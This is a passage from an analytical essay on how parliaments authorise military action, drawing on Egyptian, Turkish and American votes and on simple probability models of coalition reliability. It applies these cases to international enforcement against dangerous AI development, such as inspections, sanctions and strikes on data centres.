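Parliament had planned to vote a week earlier. The Associated Press attributes the delay to public unease about another war in Yemen, where Egypt sent tens of thousands of soldiers in the 1960s and fared badly. Reuters notes that the foreign minister and the intelligence chief were in Riyadh at the time, delivering a letter from Sisi to the Saudi crown prince. Both the unease and the trip may have contributed to the delay. If public unease could delay a vote in a chamber full of the president's supporters, the vote was perhaps slightly more than a formality.

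Saudi Arabia therefore knows that parliament will not stop Egypt from helping. It does not know what Egypt would send, or how soon.

### Turkey's treaty and the separate vote on troops

Turkey began with a treaty, the Mecca Joint Defence Agreement, which it signed with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan on 7 August 2026. Under the agreement, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia started after the signing, so the obligation was no longer hypothetical when Turkish deputies voted on 5 November. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s parliament ratifies Mecca pact in boost to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that they approved ratification by 279 votes to 119. Opponents said the pact could draw Turkey into regional wars and create unclear military duties without enough parliamentary oversight.

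Al-Monitor's *Turkey's parliament set to ratify defence pact with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan* (2026) explains that ratifying the pact does not authorise a deployment, which needs a separate mandate. The government had also told deputies that the defence clause would not operate automatically. Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament approves defense pact with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan* describes an official memorandum under which the members would consult first and each would then act under its own constitution. The government's assurance mostly closes the loophole in Article 92 for deployments that a treaty requires.

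A deputy from the ruling AKP told Reuters on 21 October that the government would submit the troop mandate once parliament had ratified the pact (Al-Monitor's *Turkey plans mandate to send military personnel to Saudi Arabia* (2026)). He ruled out offensive operations and expected Turkey to provide technical support at first, according to Geo News' *Turkiye plans mandate to send military personnel to Saudi Arabia* (2026). It is not clear whether the government has since submitted the mandate.

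A motion to send soldiers under the pact would probably pass. The World Socialist Web Site's *Turkish parliament approves Mecca defense pact amid Middle East war* (2026) lists the votes on the pact by party. The AKP and its nationalist ally supplied 246 of the 279 votes in favour, and another 25 came from the CHP, which had opposed the American request as a bloc in 2003. The two largest parties that opposed the pact had 64 members absent, but the bill would have passed by 279 to 183 even if all of them had voted no. Still, approving a treaty is easier than sending soldiers, and the American request failed in March 2003 despite the AKP's large majority.

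The treaty is much harder to leave than a mandate. It has no expiry date, and a member can withdraw only after ten years, with three months' notice. Euronews' *Mekke Anlaşması TBMM'de* (2026) puts this clause at the centre of the debate in parliament. If the opposition wins the next election, it will inherit the duty to help Saudi Arabia, but it could lawfully offer spare parts and refuse to send troops. Because the treaty is vague about what help Turkey must give, Saudi Arabia will learn what it will receive only when the Turkish parliament votes on a mandate.

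### Two American authorisations

In January 1955 Communist China was attacking small islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, then usually called Formosa. President Eisenhower asked Congress for authority to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. Congress granted it within five days, by 410 votes to 3 in the House and 85 to 3 in the Senate. The Formosa Resolution also covered "related positions and territories", so Beijing could not be sure whether the Americans would fight for the islands just off the Chinese coast.

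China began shelling those islands again in 1958, and American warships escorted Taiwanese supply ships without a new vote. Congress had given its consent more than three years earlier, and for an ally this is how early consent is meant to work. The expiry clause was the weak point, because the resolution was to end when the president reported that the area was reasonably secure, and no president ever did. Congress repealed the resolution in 1974, two years after Richard Nixon visited Beijing.

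The United States also had a defence treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate had approved in 1955. President Carter ended it by giving a year's notice in December 1978, without asking the Senate. Members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case. A legislature's approval of a treaty therefore does not guarantee that a later president will keep it.

The authorisation that Congress passed three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had even fewer limits. It let the president use force against those he determined had planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured the people responsible. It named no country and set no end date. Only one member of Congress voted against it.

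Critics say the 2001 authorisation has outlived its purpose, and the record mostly supports them. Presidents of both parties have cited it for operations in more than a dozen countries. In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch but was by then al-Qaeda's open rival. In 2015 Obama asked Congress for a new authorisation with a three-year limit, but Congress never voted on it. In December 2025 Congress repealed its authorisations for the wars against Saddam Hussein's Iraq, 22 years after his fall, but left the 2001 authorisation in place.

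The best defence of the 2001 text is that terrorist groups split, move and change their names, so a fixed list of enemies would soon have been useless. Congress also kept funding the operations, but members could do that without taking a position on any particular war, which suited many of them. Doing nothing is often the safest course for legislators, and it leaves an authorisation without an expiry date in force.

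Expiry dates force parliaments to vote again, but not necessarily to debate the mission seriously. The Bundestag renewed its Afghan mandates for almost 20 years. Repeal can also come too late or have no effect. In 1971 Congress repealed the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which had authorised the Vietnam War, but Nixon fought on for two more years, claiming authority as commander-in-chief.

### Why a spare partner helps so much

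Suppose a plan depends on four partners, and each has a 90 per cent chance of acting when asked. (These figures are only illustrative; nobody has measured such a chance.) If the partners decide independently, all four act with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

If any three would be enough, the plan succeeds with probability

0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 0.95

One spare partner cuts the risk of failure from about one in three to one in twenty.

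Consent in advance would help a coalition less than redesigning the plan so that it would still work if a partner dropped out. Suppose each of four partners has a 10 per cent risk of not acting, half from a reluctant government and half from a reluctant parliament. If all four parliaments consented early, each partner's chance of acting would rise to about 95 per cent, and the chance that all four acted would rise to 81 per cent.

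That isn't always possible. Many countries can supply a squadron of aircraft, but perhaps only one has a runway close enough to the target.

The assumption of independence is also wrong. Governments and parliaments look at the same evidence, fear the same retaliation and watch one another, as the White House seems to have done after the British vote on Syria. Suppose that in 80 per cent of crises the evidence is so clear that every partner acts, while in the other 20 per cent it is doubtful and each partner has an even chance of acting. Each one still acts 90 per cent of the time overall, but the results change:

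| | Independent decisions | Linked decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All four act | 66% | 81% |
| At least three act | 95% | 86% |

If partners tend to refuse in the same crises, a plan that needs all of them is more likely to succeed than if they decided independently. A spare partner is less useful, though, because it tends to drop out when the others do. A coalition that wants a spare should therefore look for partners that would refuse for different reasons, such as one that fears retaliation and another with a difficult junior party in its government.

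In this example, the refusals all happen when the evidence is doubtful. Early consent would therefore make the most difference in the crises where a refusal is most likely to be right.

### What parliaments could approve early for AI restraint

Advance consent suits tasks that legislators can describe without knowing the target, and where a mistake could be reversed. Domestic inspections and sharing data on the location of AI chips both fit this description well. Parliaments could also approve penalties in advance, such as export controls or asset freezes, that start automatically when a state refuses an inspection. They could approve naval patrols against chip smuggling for a year at a time.

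Defending a partner against retaliation is also well suited to advance consent. A state that lends a base for enforcement may face missile attacks, and the Egyptian vote shows how other states could promise it air defence in advance. Legislators would find this easier to support than an attack, and the promise would make the base easier to obtain. The Turkish parliament could also admit allied aircraft under a standing mandate, as it did in 2014.

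An air strike on a data centre, or a cyberattack that destroys one, would need a new decision. A parliament voting a year earlier would not know the most important facts: who owns the data centre, how good the evidence is and how the owner might retaliate. German law supports the same conclusion, since the government could hardly write a valid motion for an attack on an unknown country.

Even the milder tasks need a precise trigger. A mandate "to prevent superintelligence" would repeat the mistake of 2001, because the government using it would decide what it covered. A numerical limit on computing is better but goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's treaty drafters assume, after three years a developer could stay under the limit and still build a system that would have needed 27 times as much computing when parliament set the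 limit. This is a good reason for mandates to expire every year and for each renewal to set a new limit.

Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has been met. If the government decides, it can authorise itself to act. An international inspectorate would be more trustworthy, but under MIRI's draft it would at first answer only to the United States and China, and either country might protect a project of its own. A parliament could require both its government and the inspectors to agree, which would make mistakes less likely but lengthen delays.

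Some parliaments could insist on a vote soon after the government first uses authority granted in advance. This works for sanctions and patrols, which a government can stop, but not for a one-night bombing raid, which would be over before the vote.

### Showing legislators secret evidence

A fresh vote has little value if legislators cannot see the evidence, and meeting in closed session does not guarantee that they will. Egypt's parliament held a closed session in October 2026, and some members still complained that they knew almost nothing about the mission.

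A small committee with security clearance could read the intelligence, question the analysts and tell the full chamber whether the evidence supports the government's claim, without revealing the source. For AI, the committee would need its own technical staff, because a politician cannot judge whether a pattern of electricity use indicates a forbidden training run. Before any crisis, the committee could examine how the intelligence services would recognise such a run and how often their method gives false alarms.

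Legislators who have access to the material may not read it. Before Congress voted on Iraq in October 2002, senators could consult a classified intelligence assessment of about 90 pages, but reportedly only about six read beyond the five-page summary. The full text included objections from State Department analysts, who did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, knew the document and voted against the war. Senators who had not read it would have to trust a few colleagues like him, who could not fully explain their reasons.

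### The case for keeping the veto

The best argument against early consent is that a late vote can stop a mistaken attack. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles, without a vote in Congress. Officials said a soil sample contained a chemical used to make nerve gas. Outside experts disputed this, and the government later released the factory owner's frozen assets without proving its case. It would be just as easy to misjudge what a data centre is used for.

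The US Congress and the British Parliament approved the Iraq war on the basis of false intelligence. The Turkish parliament refused to help, but mostly for reasons unrelated to whether Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Parliaments sometimes keep their countries out of mistaken wars, but there is little evidence that they are good at recognizing which wars are mistakes.

A veto is a useful filter only if legislators reject a larger share of mistaken proposals than of sound ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and that parliament rejects half of the mistaken ones and a tenth of the justified ones. The veto then prevents ten wrongful attacks and eight justified ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which error is worse. With AI, both could be terrible, since a mistaken strike might start a war between nuclear powers and blocking a justified one might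 let someone finish a system that nobody can control. People who consider the second danger worse will want fewer vetoes, and studies of past votes cannot show whether they are right about that.

A vote can also give a justified attack legitimacy, though perhaps only for a while. The Commons vote on Iraq did not protect Tony Blair after Saddam was found to have had no weapons of mass destruction. Many MPs then felt Blair had misled them, which arguably made things worse for him. Consent lends more legitimacy if it is public and the evidence holds up. Egypt's unpublished vote tally will not help Sisi much if the mission goes badly. A vote taken years before a strike would not help a leader much either, because those who supported it could say they had never agreed to that particular strike.

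The remaining argument, Schelling's, is that a government with a stubborn parliament can get better terms from its ally. If so, early consent gives away a bargaining advantage. The evidence for this argument is thin. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies edited by Peter Evans, Harold Jacobson and Robert Putnam, found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and that doing so rarely worked. In 2003 Turkey's ministers used delay to raise their price, then lost both the vote and most of the money. In 2014 the government already had parliament's consent, but it still bargained over the İncirlik base for nine months, because the Americans could not use the base until the government agreed.
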